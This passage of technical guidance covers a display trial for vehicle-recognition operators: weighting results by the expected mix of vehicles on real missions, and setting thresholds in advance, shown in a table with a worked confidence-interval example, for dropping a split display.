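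Unfamiliar vehicles make up 30% of this trial but may be far rarer on real missions. The engineers should calculate the average loss for each type of vehicle, then weight those averages by the mix they expect on real missions. At least one session should use that mix throughout, because operators who expect unfamiliar vehicles will look harder for them.

Before the trial starts, the engineers should write down what would make them drop the split. The example thresholds below compare the full split with the number and warning.

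| Measure | Drop the split if |
|---|---|
| Average cost per vehicle, including time | The 95% confidence interval for the saving includes zero |
| Correct acceptance | It falls by more than 3 percentage points |
| Correct rejection of unfamiliar vehicles with high scores | It falls at all |
| Missed radio calls | They rise by more than 5 percentage points |

Suppose the split saves an average of 0.1 units per vehicle, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.3. The engineers should drop it despite the favourable average, because the simpler display is easier to learn and has fewer parts that can fail. Likewise, they should go back to one number if the warning does not improve on it. The software can still record both estimates for the planners and maintainers.
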